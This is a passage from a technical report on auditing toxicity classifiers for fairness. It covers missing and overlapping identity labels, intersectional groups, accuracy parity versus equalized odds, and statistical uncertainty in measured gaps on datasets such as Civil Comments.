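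For Civil Comments, ρ is uncertain. If religion's share of the comments is between 3.4% and 15%, as estimated earlier, annotators labelled between 23% and 100% of the group. The overall false positive rate can sometimes lower the upper bound on the group's rate. If the classifier flags 5% of all harmless comments and the group makes up 15% of them, it cannot flag more than a third of the group's harmless comments.

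Worst-case bounds of this kind are reliable but often wide. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) studied a case where a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while census data link occupation to ethnicity. They calculated two fairness measures, a ratio and a difference of approval rates, for every combination of the variables that was consistent with both sources. The resulting range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulated cases. The simulations did not test equalized odds.

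Equalized odds is particularly sensitive to such uncertainty. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated worst-case values for several fairness measures on 14 datasets. Equalized odds was less robust than the false positive or false negative rate alone, because it takes the larger of two differences and either one could be badly wrong. When they allowed up to 5% of people to be missing from one census dataset and up to 5% of the true labels to be wrong, the upper bound on the equalized odds gap reached its maximum possible value. Small percentages can matter this much because a small group may make up less than 5% of the population.

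An analyst can get narrower bounds by assuming a limit on how selective the annotation was. If s₁/s₀ is between ½ and 2, the true odds are between half and twice the measured odds of 0.50. The true rate is then between 0.20 and 0.50, so the group-to-overall gap is at least 0.08. The analyst can also calculate how selective the annotation would have to be to explain the whole gap. The overall rate of 0.12 corresponds to odds of 0.136, so s₁/s₀ would have to be 0.50/0.136, or about 3.7.

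Whether 3.7 is realistic depends on how annotators treated different wordings. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* suggests judging an unknown influence by comparing it with influences recorded in the data. An analyst could compare the annotation rate for comments containing "Muslims" with the rate for comments that only mention Ramadan or a mosque. If annotators chose comments at random within each wording, s₁/s₀ cannot exceed the ratio of the highest annotation rate to the lowest, which is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 in the example. This is just below 3.7, so selective annotation could explain almost all of the gap, but not all of it.

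## Comments that mention several groups

Baldini and colleagues write that equalized odds stays valid "even when there is overlap between the protected groups". They mean the overlap caused by unlabelled comments about religion in the recorded complement, which would disappear if annotators checked every comment. But many comments mention several identities. In the Jigsaw test data, 40% of the comments labelled male are also labelled female, and further annotation cannot remove this overlap.

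The identity questions cover all identities at once, so the combinations are recorded for every annotated comment. The harder task is interpreting the error rates when the same comment counts towards several of them.

### Each group against all comments

Suppose a test set has 20,000 harmless comments. Of these, 1,000 mention men, 1,000 mention women, and 400 of them mention both:

| Harmless comments | Number | Flagged | False positive rate |
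|---|---|---|---|
| Mention men only | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Mention women only | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Mention both | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Mention neither | 18,400 | 700 | 3.8% |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

The classifier flags 180 of the 1,000 comments that mention men, so the male group's false positive rate is 0.18. It flags 240 of the 1,000 that mention women, so the female group's rate is 0.24. The overall rate is 0.05, so the group-to-overall gaps are 0.13 and 0.19. The 400 comments that mention both men and women count towards both group rates. This is not a problem, because each gap compares one group with all comments, and the groups do not have to be separate under the definition.

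The conversion to the group-to-complement gap works as before, because every harmless comment either mentions men or does not. The male group makes up 5% of harmless comments, so its gap becomes 0.13/0.95 = 0.137. Counting directly gives the same gap, because the complement has 820 flags in 19,000 comments, a rate of 0.043.

However, an analyst can no longer calculate the overall rate by combining the groups. Adding the flagged comments in the male group, the female group and the group that mentions neither gives 1,120 instead of 1,000, because the 120 flagged comments in both groups are counted twice. Yang and colleagues note that their weighted average of confusion matrices also holds only when each case belongs to exactly one group.

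### Comparing two groups directly

To find out whether the classifier treats comments about men and women differently, an analyst might subtract one group's rate from the other's. Let s be the share of each group that also belongs to the other. Let u_M and u_F be the rates among men-only and women-only comments, and b the rate among comments that mention both. Then

m_M = (1 − s)u_M + sb,

m_F = (1 − s)u_F + sb.

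The shared comments contribute the same amount to each rate and cancel out in the subtraction:

m_M − m_F = (1 − s)(u_M − u_F).

When the two groups share 40% of their comments, the measured difference is 0.6 times the difference between the unshared parts. In the example, the classifier flags women-only comments 10 points more often than men-only comments, but the two group rates differ by 6 points. If the groups shared 90% of their comments, the same 10-point difference would produce a measured difference of one point.

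The shared comments cancel completely only if the groups are of equal size. In the Civil Comments training data, 44,484 comments have the label male and 53,429 the label female. If 40% of the male comments are shared there too, they make up only 33% of the female group. Write t for this second share. The difference is then

m_M − m_F = (1 − s)u_M − (1 − t)u_F + (s − t)b.

Suppose the classifier flags 12% of comments that mention only men, 12% of those that mention only women, and 30% of those that mention both. The overall rate is then 19.2% for comments that mention men and 18.0% for comments that mention women. The rate for men is slightly higher only because comments that mention both groups make up a larger share of the comments that mention men.

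An analyst can avoid both distortions by comparing men-only comments with women-only comments. This comparison is narrower because it excludes comments that discuss both men and women. The group-to-overall gaps include those comments, so both results are worth reporting together.

### Which identity is responsible?

The gap between a group's rate and the overall rate is well defined when groups overlap, but it doesn't show that the group's identity caused the gap. In the example, men-only comments make up 60% of the male group and have a rate 0.05 above the overall rate, which contributes 0.03 to the male gap of 0.13. The other 40% also mention women and have a rate 0.25 above the overall rate, which contributes 0.10. More than three-quarters of the male gap therefore comes from comments that also mention women.

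In the table, comments that mention men have a higher false positive rate than comments that don't, by 6 points when women are not mentioned and by 10 points when they are. These differences still don't isolate the effect of mentioning men, because comments that mention both sexes may more often be about divorce or harassment, and the classifier may be reacting to the vocabulary of those topics.

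Some phrases mention many groups at once. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) reprints a harmless post about women and "non-white people" being disadvantaged in hiring. The post is labeled with every racial group in the dataset except White, six in all. If a toxicity classifier tended to flag harmless posts containing "non-white" as toxic, the false positive rates of all six groups would rise together, and an auditor could easily mistake this for six separate biases.

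Baldini and colleagues report equalized odds gaps for BERT of 0.13 for male comments and 0.12 for female comments. They infer that the problem is the discussion of gender in general, rather than one gender. That may be true, but similar gaps could also arise if the classifier over-flagged only comments that mention both men and women. For example, if it over-flagged those comments by 30 percentage points, and they made up 40% of male comments and 33% of female comments, the male gap would be about 0.12 and the female gap about 0.10.

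Comments that mention two identities can also be more likely to be annotated, because Jigsaw's preselection models have two chances to detect them. Suppose the models detect each mention independently with a probability of one half. They then find half of the men-only comments but three-quarters of those that mention both identities. In the example, the annotated part of the male group would contain 300 men-only comments with 30 flags and 300 comments that mention both identities with 90 flags. Its measured false positive rate would be 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the measured overlap would be 50% instead of 40%. The 40% overlap in the real data may be too high for the same reason.

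### Equal groups with unequal intersections

Even a gap of zero for every single group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The next table divides harmless comments into four sets of equal size, according to whether they mention race and religion, and gives the false positive rate in each:

| | Mentions race | Does not mention race | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions religion | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
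| Does not mention religion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole column | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The false positive rate is 0.2 overall, and it is also 0.2 for the race group, the religion group and the complement of each. If the true positive rates are equal too, the classifier satisfies equalized odds for race and for religion. Yet it flags harmless comments that mention both race and religion three times as often as those that mention only one of them.

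Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. As an example of a failure at an intersection, Yang and colleagues mention facial recognition software that performed particularly badly for Black women. They distinguish three ways of forming groups from M attributes that are each present or absent:

- Independent groups use one attribute at a time, such as all comments that mention religion and all that do not. There are 2M of these, and they overlap.
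- Intersectional groups fix every attribute, such as comments that mention religion and women but not race. There are 2^M of these, and each comment belongs to exactly one.
- "Gerrymandering" groups fix any selection of attributes and ignore the rest. Each attribute can be present, absent or ignored, so there are 3^M. This count includes the set of all comments, for which every attribute is ignored.

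| Attributes M | Independent, 2M | Intersectional, 2^M | Gerrymandering, 3^M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 24 | 48 | 16.8 million | 282 billion |

Yang and colleagues prove that fairness for all intersectional groups implies fairness for the larger, overlapping groups. For equalized odds the reason is simple. Within one toxicity class, a group such as "mentions religion" is made up of intersections that do not share any comments, so its rate m_g is a weighted average of their rates m_c. If w_c is the fraction of the group in intersection c, then

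|m_g − m| = |Σ w_c(m_c − m)| ≤ Σ w_c|m_c − m|.

If every intersection is within 0.02 of the overall rate, the right-hand side is at most 0.02, and so is the group's gap. Small gaps for single groups do not guarantee small gaps for intersections. In the table of four rates, all the single groups have a gap of zero, but each intersection differs from the overall rate by 0.1. Fairness for all 3^M groups implies intersectional fairness, but only because those groups include the intersections.

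The perfect cancellation in the table is unlikely in real comments, because the classifier would have to over-flag comments that mention both groups or neither and under-flag those that mention exactly one. A more plausible danger is that a large group's average hides a high false positive rate in a small intersection. Suppose 5% of the harmless comments about religion also mention race, and the classifier flags 30% of these but only 5% of the others, the same as its overall rate on harmless comments. The religion group's rate is then 6.25%, and its gap of 1.25 percentage points looks negligible.

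Testing every intersection is rarely possible. Civil Comments has 24 identity fields, which allow 16.8 million combinations, but only two million comments, so most intersections must be empty. Many of the others contain a handful of comments, too few for a reliable rate. Three broad topics produce only eight intersections, which is manageable, but Baldini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study intersections.

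Missing labels affect some intersections more than others. An analyst can treat comments that mention both race and religion like any other group and compare the labelled ones with all comments in the class, provided that annotators checked flagged and unflagged comments in equal proportion. Identifying comments that mention religion but not race, for example, also requires evidence that race is absent, which a blank field doesn't provide. Comments that mention neither are the hardest to identify, because reading blanks as zeros puts nearly all unchecked comments in this group.

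### What merged groups hide

One way to simplify the task is to merge identities. Overlap was among the reasons that Baldini and colleagues gave for using broad groups. A comment about men and women then counts once, under gender. But a comment about Muslim women still counts under both religion and gender, and differences within each broad group disappear from view. For BERT, they also report the gaps for every identity with at least 100 test comments. These are the figures before any correction of the classifier:

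| Merged group | Gap | Gaps of the identities within it |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.18 | Muslim 0.20, Christian 0.10, Jewish 0.06 |
| Race | 0.10 | Black 0.13, White 0.12 |
| Gender | 0.10 | LGBT 0.15, male 0.13, female 0.12 |

The merged figure for religion is close to the Muslim gap but three times the Jewish one. The separate figures suggest that the problem is mainly with comments about Islam, whereas someone who saw only the merged figure would conclude that the classifier has a problem with religious topics in general. A fix might start with comments about Islam, but that depends on whether the classifier flags too many harmless comments or misses abuse, which the table does not show.

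Overlap can explain why each merged gap for race and gender is smaller than every gap listed beside it, although an average should lie between the highest and lowest values. In the earlier example with men and women, if the classifier flagged 10% of women-only comments instead of 20%, the male and female groups would both have a rate of 180/1,000, or 18%. The merged group would have 240 flags in 1,600 comments, or 15%. The rate falls because comments that mention both men and women, which the classifier flags most often, make up 40% of each separate group but only 25% of the merged one. Measured against all comments, the two separate gaps would be 0.13 and the merged gap 0.10.

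This comes close to Baldini's figures for male, female and gender, but other explanations are possible. The merged race group also includes identities too rare for the table, such as Asian and Latino, which may have smaller gaps. The equalized odds gap is also the larger of two differences, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. If comments about White people had an unusual true positive rate and comments about Black people an unusual false positive rate, merging the groups would dilute both differences. Choosing between these explanations would require both error rates for each identity and the size of each overlap.

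The gap for a merged group can be smaller than the gaps for the identities it combines. A site that accepted gaps up to 0.11 would pass this classifier on race and gender but fail it on all five separate identities.

### Reporting the worst slice

The WILDS version of Civil Comments keeps the identities more separate. It uses eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. It splits each by toxicity, which makes 16 slices, and reports the lowest accuracy in any slice. The slices overlap because a comment that mentions several identities can count in several slices.

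Each slice contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments, so accuracy in a toxic slice is the group's true positive rate, and accuracy in a non-toxic slice is 1 minus its false positive rate. The 16 figures are the group rates that equalized odds uses, but with nothing to compare them with.

Accuracy on the worst group can fall below 50%. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) tested a simple classifier that scores comments by the words and word pairs they contain. It correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and wrongly flagged the rest. For non-toxic comments that mention Muslims, accuracy was 60.1%. Mansouri used 18 slices rather than the standard 16, and gave toxic comments extra weight in training, which encourages a classifier to flag more. The results show that a simple word-based filter can wrongly flag much harmless discussion of race,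 but they come from a single training run and are weak evidence about current language models.

Worst-group accuracy has two advantages over the equalized odds gap. First, it penalizes a classifier that flags nothing. Such a classifier has a gap of zero, which is a perfect score, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misses every toxic comment. Second, it can be calculated without an overall rate or a rate for comments that don't mention the group, so only positive identity labels matter. It is still reliable only if annotators checked representative comments within each slice.

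The minimum accuracy does not measure unequal treatment. If the 44.0% were typical of all harmless comments, the classifier would perform terribly for every group but still be fair by the standard of equalized odds. Mansouri's two figures do show a 16-point difference between groups in the same toxicity class, which would not be visible from the minimum alone. The slices also cover only single identities. In the example with race and religion, accuracy is 80% on every non-toxic slice defined by one topic, but 70% on the worst intersection.

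### A gap over all intersections

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use a measure that takes intersections into account. They built toxicity classifiers from the outputs of large language models such as GPT-4o, and wanted equal false positive rates for comments about Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism.

Their basic measure is for groups that do not overlap. It is the largest difference between any two of them:

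gap = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = 0)|, over all pairs of groups a and a′.

The version for equalized odds also takes the maximum over the true classes. When a comment can mention any combination of five religions, A is a list of five zeros and ones, one for each religion. It has 2^5 = 32 possible values, including one for comments that mention none of the five.

Comparing intersections avoids the problem of shared comments because each comment belongs to exactly one intersection. In the example with men and women, the rates for the two whole groups differ by 0.06. The largest difference between intersections is 0.26, between comments that mention both groups and comments that mention neither. Part of that increase comes from using comments that mention neither group as the reference point, but intersections also separate out the comments that the classifier treats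 worst.

A maximum over many small sets is unreliable because a few comments can determine it. On Civil Comments, Xian and colleagues therefore weight the false positive gap to make it statistically more stable. However, any weighting that favours large intersections can hide large gaps in small ones. Suppose 50 of 20,000 harmless comments mention both Judaism and Islam, and the classifier flags 45% of those 50, against 5% of harmless comments overall. Multiplying the difference of 0.40 by the intersection's share of comments would reduce it to 0.001, so the classifier could still score well. A report that gives a weighted gap should also include the unweighted rates for intersections large enough to measure.

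If missing group labels are set to zero, a comment about Islam that was never checked for group mentions gets the same labels as a comment that mentions none of the five groups. The pairwise gap therefore lacks the protection against missing labels that the overall rate offers.

### Would equal accuracy be fairer?

Gupta and colleagues argue for abandoning equalized odds when a text can concern several groups. They prefer accuracy parity, which requires the same share of correct decisions in every group. They study how to detect which groups a post is about and do not evaluate toxicity classifiers. They argue that both kinds of error are equally bad in their task, because mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse.

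They also prove that a classifier generally can't satisfy both criteria. Let p be the share of positive cases in a group, which for a toxicity classifier means toxic comments. Accuracy is

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR).

If groups A and B have the same two error rates, the difference in their accuracies is

(p_A − p_B)(TPR + FPR − 1).

This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of positive cases or if TPR + FPR = 1. The algebra is correct, but Gupta and colleagues mistakenly describe the second case as random guessing. A classifier that guesses at random flags positive and negative cases equally often, so its TPR equals its FPR. When TPR + FPR = 1, the classifier is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 meets this condition and is right 95% of the time in every group, whatever the group's share of positive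 cases.

Their own numerical example undermines the argument. Of 200 posts, 100 concern group A and 20 concern group B, and the detector decides separately for each group:

| | Group | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for equalized odds | A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 50 |
| | B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 58 |
| Chosen for accuracy parity | A | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |
| | B | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 |

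The second detector is better for group B, as Gupta and colleagues point out, but it also nearly satisfies equalized odds, with a gap of 0.02. The example compares two operating points, and the second detector makes 92 errors instead of 108 because its false positive rate is lower for both groups. Equalized odds does not require a false positive rate of 0.30.

Accuracy parity is seriously flawed as a fairness measure for toxicity classifiers because it treats missed toxic comments and wrongly flagged harmless ones as interchangeable. For example, suppose two groups have 1,000 comments each, 200 of them toxic. In the first group, the classifier misses 100 toxic comments, half the total, and flags no harmless ones. In the second, it catches every toxic comment but flags 100 harmless ones, an eighth of the total. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, so the classifier satisfies accuracy parity even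 though its equalized odds gap is 0.50.

Accuracy parity can also indicate unfairness where error rates are equal. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5% for every group. Its accuracy is 88% for comments that mention homosexuality, 28% of which are toxic, and 93% for a group of comments that are 8% toxic. The difference matters because people who discuss homosexuality encounter more mistakes per comment. But a site could remove it by doubling the false positive rate for everyone else, which would help nobody. Like statistical parity, accuracy is biased when annotators prefer toxic comments.

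The experiments do not settle the question in favour of accuracy parity either. Gupta and colleagues trained detectors on two datasets and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). The share of positive cases does not affect this measure, and any classifier that satisfies equalized odds has equal balanced accuracy in all groups. The conflict they prove for ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't arise for balanced accuracy.

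On a corpus with seven racial groups, their training method reduced the difference in balanced accuracy between the best and worst group from 21.9 points with standard training to 5.5, and raised the average from 77.3% to 82.0%. An existing method that penalises unequal errors within each class reached a difference of 11.4 points and an average of 80.5%. On HateXplain, the difference was 11.0 points with standard training, 5.2 with their method and 7.3 with the existing one, with almost no change in the average. These are good results for detecting which groups a post concerns, but groups with equal balanced accuracy can still have unequal error rates. For example, one group could have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, while another has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1. The paper does not report the two rates for each group.

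A detector like this could supply missing identity labels for a toxicity audit, but satisfying equalized odds or accuracy parity is not enough to make it suitable for that use. In the numerical example, the detector chosen for equalized odds assigns 70 posts to group B, of which only 16 belong there. The detector chosen for accuracy parity assigns 56, of which 15 belong. An analyst who used either set to estimate group B's error rates would be measuring mostly posts that are not about group B.

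## Random error when few comments are labelled

The worked examples so far ignore random error in the measured rates. Two equally representative samples from the same group give different rates, and in a small group the difference can be as large as the gaps an auditor is looking for. Labelling more comments reduces this error but does not remove the bias from selective annotation.

### Which comments count

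A true positive rate is an average over toxic comments only, so its precision depends on the number of labelled group comments that are toxic. Let n be the number of labelled group comments in one toxicity class, and m₁ the group's true rate in that class. If the comments are independent of one another, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

SE = √(m₁(1 − m₁) / n).

Baldini and colleagues report a gap only for groups with at least 100 test comments. If 20 of a group's 100 comments are toxic and the true positive rate is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the measured rate could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.9. The 80 harmless comments are used only to estimate the false positive rate, which has a smaller standard error of 0.034 if the rate is 0.1.

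The next table shows the formula's results for four groups in Civil Comments. The inputs are Borkan's training counts, scaled down to the size of one test set, and an assumed true positive rate of 0.7 and false positive rate of 0.1.

| Group | Toxic comments | SE of true positive rate | Non-toxic comments | SE of false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 394 | 0.023 | 2,490 | 0.006 |
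| Homosexual | 168 | 0.035 | 425 | 0.015 |
| Transgender | 28 | 0.087 | 102 | 0.030 |
| Heterosexual | 16 | 0.115 | 54 | 0.041 |

Halving a standard error takes four times as many comments. To get the standard error of a true positive rate of 0.7 down to 0.02, an analyst needs 525 toxic comments from the group. To get 525 toxic comments that mention transgender people by random sampling, the analyst would need about 2,500 comments that mention them, which is as many as the whole training set contains. Checking toxic comments for identities first takes less labelling and does not bias the error rates.

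The formula slightly understates the random error because it treats comments as independent. Ten near-identical comments about Islam from one person would give little more information than one. Civil Comments has no user IDs, so an analyst can't group comments by author to correct for this.

### The standard error of the gap

The group-to-overall gap is the difference between two measured rates. The labelled group comments contribute to both, so the errors in the two rates are correlated, and an analyst can't calculate the gap's variance by adding the rates' variances (squared standard errors).

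Splitting the class into two sets that share no comments solves the problem. Let N be the number of comments in the class and f = n/N the labelled fraction, which earlier appeared as πq. The other N − n comments are the recorded complement, with rate m_rec. As before, the group's gaps to the whole class and to the recorded complement are related by

m₁ − m = (1 − f)(m₁ − m_rec).

This also holds for the measured rates. The errors in the two rates on the right are independent, so their variances add up:

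SE² = (1 − f)² × [ m₁(1 − m₁)/n + m_rec(1 − m_rec)/(N − n) ].

For a small group, the second term in the brackets is negligible. A test set has about 7,790 toxic comments. If 20 of them are in the group and both rates are 0.7, the first term is 0.0105 and the second is 0.00003. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.10, almost the same as the standard error of the group's rate alone.

When the two rates are equal, the formula simplifies to the standard error of the group's rate times √(1 − f). The gap is then slightly more precise than the group's rate, because random error in the group's rate moves the overall rate in the same direction.

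Ignoring the correlation between a group's rate and the overall rate matters more when the group is large. Suppose 350 of 1,000 toxic comments have the group's label, and the classifier flags 80% of these and 70% of the others. The correct standard error for the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate is 0.018. Treating the two rates as independent gives 0.026, which is about 40% too high and could make a real gap look like chance.

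If π is known, converting to the group-to-complement gap divides both the gap and its standard error by 1 − π, so the choice of reference doesn't affect how large the gap is relative to its standard error.

### Why the reported gap is too large on average

The errors in the two signed differences average out to zero over many samples. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences in absolute value, so errors in either direction tend to increase it.

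Suppose the classifier has identical error rates for the group and everyone else. Let a and b be the random errors in the measured differences in true and false positive rates. They are independent because they come from different comments. Assume they are also normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The average of |a| is then σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ, where π is the number 3.14 and not the group share. For the larger of the two, use the identity

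max(|a|, |b|) = ½(|a + b| + |a − b|).

Both a + b and a − b have standard deviation √2·σ, so the absolute value of each averages √2·σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π. Half the sum of two such averages is again

2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

With σ = 0.05, an analyst would on average report a gap of 0.056 for a perfectly fair classifier.

In toxicity data, the errors in the true and false positive rates seldom have the same standard deviation, because toxic comments are scarcer. The same steps then give an expected gap of 0.80 × √(σ_T² + σ_F²), where σ_T and σ_F are the two standard deviations. For the subgroup of 100 comments, these are about 0.102 and 0.034, so the expected gap is 0.086 even though the true gap is zero. This is within the range of 0.06 to 0.20 that Baldini and colleagues list for BERT's subgroups.

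The bias shrinks when the groups truly differ. If σ is the same for both rates and only one rate truly differs, by 2σ, the reported gap is too large by only 0.10σ on average. But if both rates differ by the same large amount, a bias of about 0.56σ remains, because the maximum selects the difference with the less favourable error.

Reporting the worst of many groups makes the bias larger. This table assumes a perfectly fair classifier, equal standard deviations and independent errors:

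| Groups compared | Expected worst gap | With σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13σ | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.65σ | 0.08 |
| 8 | 2.08σ | 0.10 |
| 24 | 2.50σ | 0.12 |

Overlapping groups share comments, so their random errors are correlated and the bias is somewhat smaller. In real data, though, the smallest groups have the largest random errors and are the most likely to have the worst measured result. The same bias makes the worst-group accuracy that *WILDS* reports lower, on average, than the true minimum.

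In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated this effect for six common summary measures of differences between groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, and all six measures overstated the true differences, even when a model was equally accurate for every group. They warn that a model can appear more unfair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups. Likewise, an audit of 24 separate identities will tend to find a larger worst gap than an audit of three broad topics, even if the classifier is equally fair to all of them.

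### Intervals for a maximum

Analysts often use the bootstrap to express the uncertainty in a gap. They draw comments at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the gap. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval.

Taking a confidence interval directly from bootstrap resamples works badly for a maximum of absolute values. The original sample already contains random error, and resampling adds about as much again. For a fair classifier, if the estimated rates of two groups each have standard deviation σ, the average gap between them rises from 1.13σ in the original sample to about 1.60σ in the resamples. The interval will also almost never include zero, because an absolute value can't be negative.

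Lum and colleagues measured how much random error inflates a related summary, the variance of a model's performance across groups. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so they subtract that mean. Suppose the true positive rates of eight groups have an observed variance of 0.0064 (a standard deviation of 0.08). If each rate has a standard error of 0.07, the corrected variance is 0.0064 − 0.0049 = 0.0015, and the corrected standard deviation is about 0.04.

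For bootstrap samples, the correction subtracts roughly twice as much, to allow for the error that resampling adds. In simulations with 100 groups of about 50 people each, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance at most 15% of the time, compared with 93% to 99.7% for intervals with the double correction. On a census dataset, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

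The double correction applies to the variance, not to the maximum that defines the equalized odds gap. For the gap, a simple alternative is to calculate intervals for the two signed differences and combine them. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) tests equalized odds in a similar way, using two tests at the 2.5% significance level to keep the chance of any false alarm within 5%. For intervals, this means using 2.24 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Joshi's own p-values are doubtful because the study treats results from 250 models with almost identical training data as independent.

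Suppose a group has a true positive rate of 0.70 against 0.80 overall, and a false positive rate of 0.10 against 0.05. The table gives the intervals for the subgroup of 100 comments and for a group the size of religion in the Civil Comments test set, assuming that 14% of its 3,316 labelled comments are toxic:

| | 20 toxic, 80 non-toxic | 464 toxic, 2,852 non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true positive rate | −0.33 to 0.13 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
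| Difference in false positive rate | −0.03 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 to 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The upper limit for the gap is the largest absolute value in either interval. For the lower limit, the analyst takes the smallest absolute value in each interval and keeps the larger of the two. Both groups have a measured gap of 0.10, but for the small group this is compatible with no gap and also with a gap three times as large.

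The intervals have to be wider when there are more groups. The same method requires about three standard errors on either side for eight groups with two rates each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) cites a bootstrap method by Cherian and Candès that gives bounds for many groups at once.

### How small is too small?

The formula for the standard error is unreliable in very small groups. If the classifier flags all ten toxic comments in a group, the measured rate is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero. The bootstrap gives the same misleading estimate, because every resample contains only flagged comments.

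Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, give an example from census data in which one group had only two members. The standard 95% interval for the difference in the rate of positive decisions ran from −0.204 to −0.192, and the bootstrap interval was the same. Both intervals exclude zero, which suggests a disparity, but two people are too few to prove one.

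For small groups, the intervals come from a Bayesian method instead, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the counts. In the two-person group, the interval for the difference became −0.19 to 0.49, which includes zero, so there may be no difference. For the ten toxic comments, the same method puts the true positive rate between 0.72 and 1.00.

Ferrara and colleagues use the standard method only if each combination of group and decision contains at least 30 cases. For a true positive rate, this requires at least 30 flagged and 30 missed toxic comments from the group. If the classifier misses 30% of toxic comments, the group needs about 100 toxic comments. If 20% of the group's comments are toxic, it needs 500 comments in total, which is also the cut-off in the Kaggle competition. Baldini's minimum of 100 is too low by this standard.

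A minimum size is a crude rule, however, and leaving out small groups hides how the classifier treats them. Even with a good test, a group can be too small for any result to count as evidence, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as a "no-power" zone. If 90% of all cases get a negative decision, a group needs at least 35 members before a test can show that it gets such decisions too often, even if every member gets one. For the subgroup with 20 toxic comments, the test needs a difference of about 0.3 in the true positive rate to detect it four times out of five.

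An auditor who finds no significant gap for a group with few labelled comments has learned very little. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found that the intervals for false negative rates in hospital data were wide and mostly overlapped. They concluded that their samples were too small, not that the model performed equally well for everyone. For language data, *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) proposes intervals based on Bernstein bounds, which limit how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. It concludes that the datasets researchers use to measure bias need to be much larger.

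### Borrowing information from other groups

When more labels are too expensive, an analyst can get better estimates for small groups by using data from the others. The basic method is shrinkage, which moves each group's rate towards the average across groups, and moves it further if the group is small. In the empirical Bayes version, a group keeps the fraction

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

of its distance from the average, where τ is the estimated standard deviation of the true rates across groups.

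Suppose the average true positive rate is 0.70 and τ is 0.05. If a group has a measured rate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, its estimate keeps a fifth of the measured distance from the average and becomes 0.66. With a standard error of 0.02, it would keep 86% of that distance and become 0.53.

Herlihy and colleagues compared several such methods on samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Shrinkage made the estimates much more accurate, especially in these small groups. Their own method is a regression that pools groups with a feature in common, such as all patients over 80. It performed about as well as simple shrinkage and also gave reliable confidence intervals, up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

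*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to several organizations that use the same model. Each shares only summary statistics for its groups, and adding data from even one other organization made the estimates more accurate. This could suit websites that use the same toxicity classifier, since they would not have to share any comments. However, *SureMap* assumes that groups do not overlap. Khodak and colleagues mention overlap as a possible extension but do not test it, so an analyst would have to apply the method to intersections such as "mentions men but not women".

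Shrinkage has a serious drawback in a fairness audit: it assumes that small groups resemble the rest. If the classifier catches only half of the abuse against a small group, a shrunken estimate of 0.66 hides most of the problem. Shrunken rates are useful for deciding which groups to examine next, but a small gap between them is weak evidence of fairness. A report should also give the raw counts.

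Gao and Gronsbell's *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) covers the case where every example has a group label but only a few have a true label. Their method predicts the missing true labels from the model's scores and other information. In two medical audits, this cut the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of true labels would. The method would suit a site that knows which identities its comments mention but has had few of those comments rated for toxicity. Civil Comments has the opposite problem, since it has toxicity ratings but lacks identity labels.

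### Variation between trained models

So far the classifier has been fixed and only the test comments have varied, but training is also partly random. When Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect toxicity, a number called the random seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layers. They trained each model with several seeds and tested all versions on the same comments.

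On Civil Comments, the equalized odds gap varied by up to 0.05 between random seeds. On HateXplain, it varied by 0.15 or more for several models when the group was religion. The gap varied most for DeBERTa-large, a model with 400 million parameters. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while the model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Someone choosing between these versions by accuracy could have picked one of the fairest models in the study or one of the least fair.

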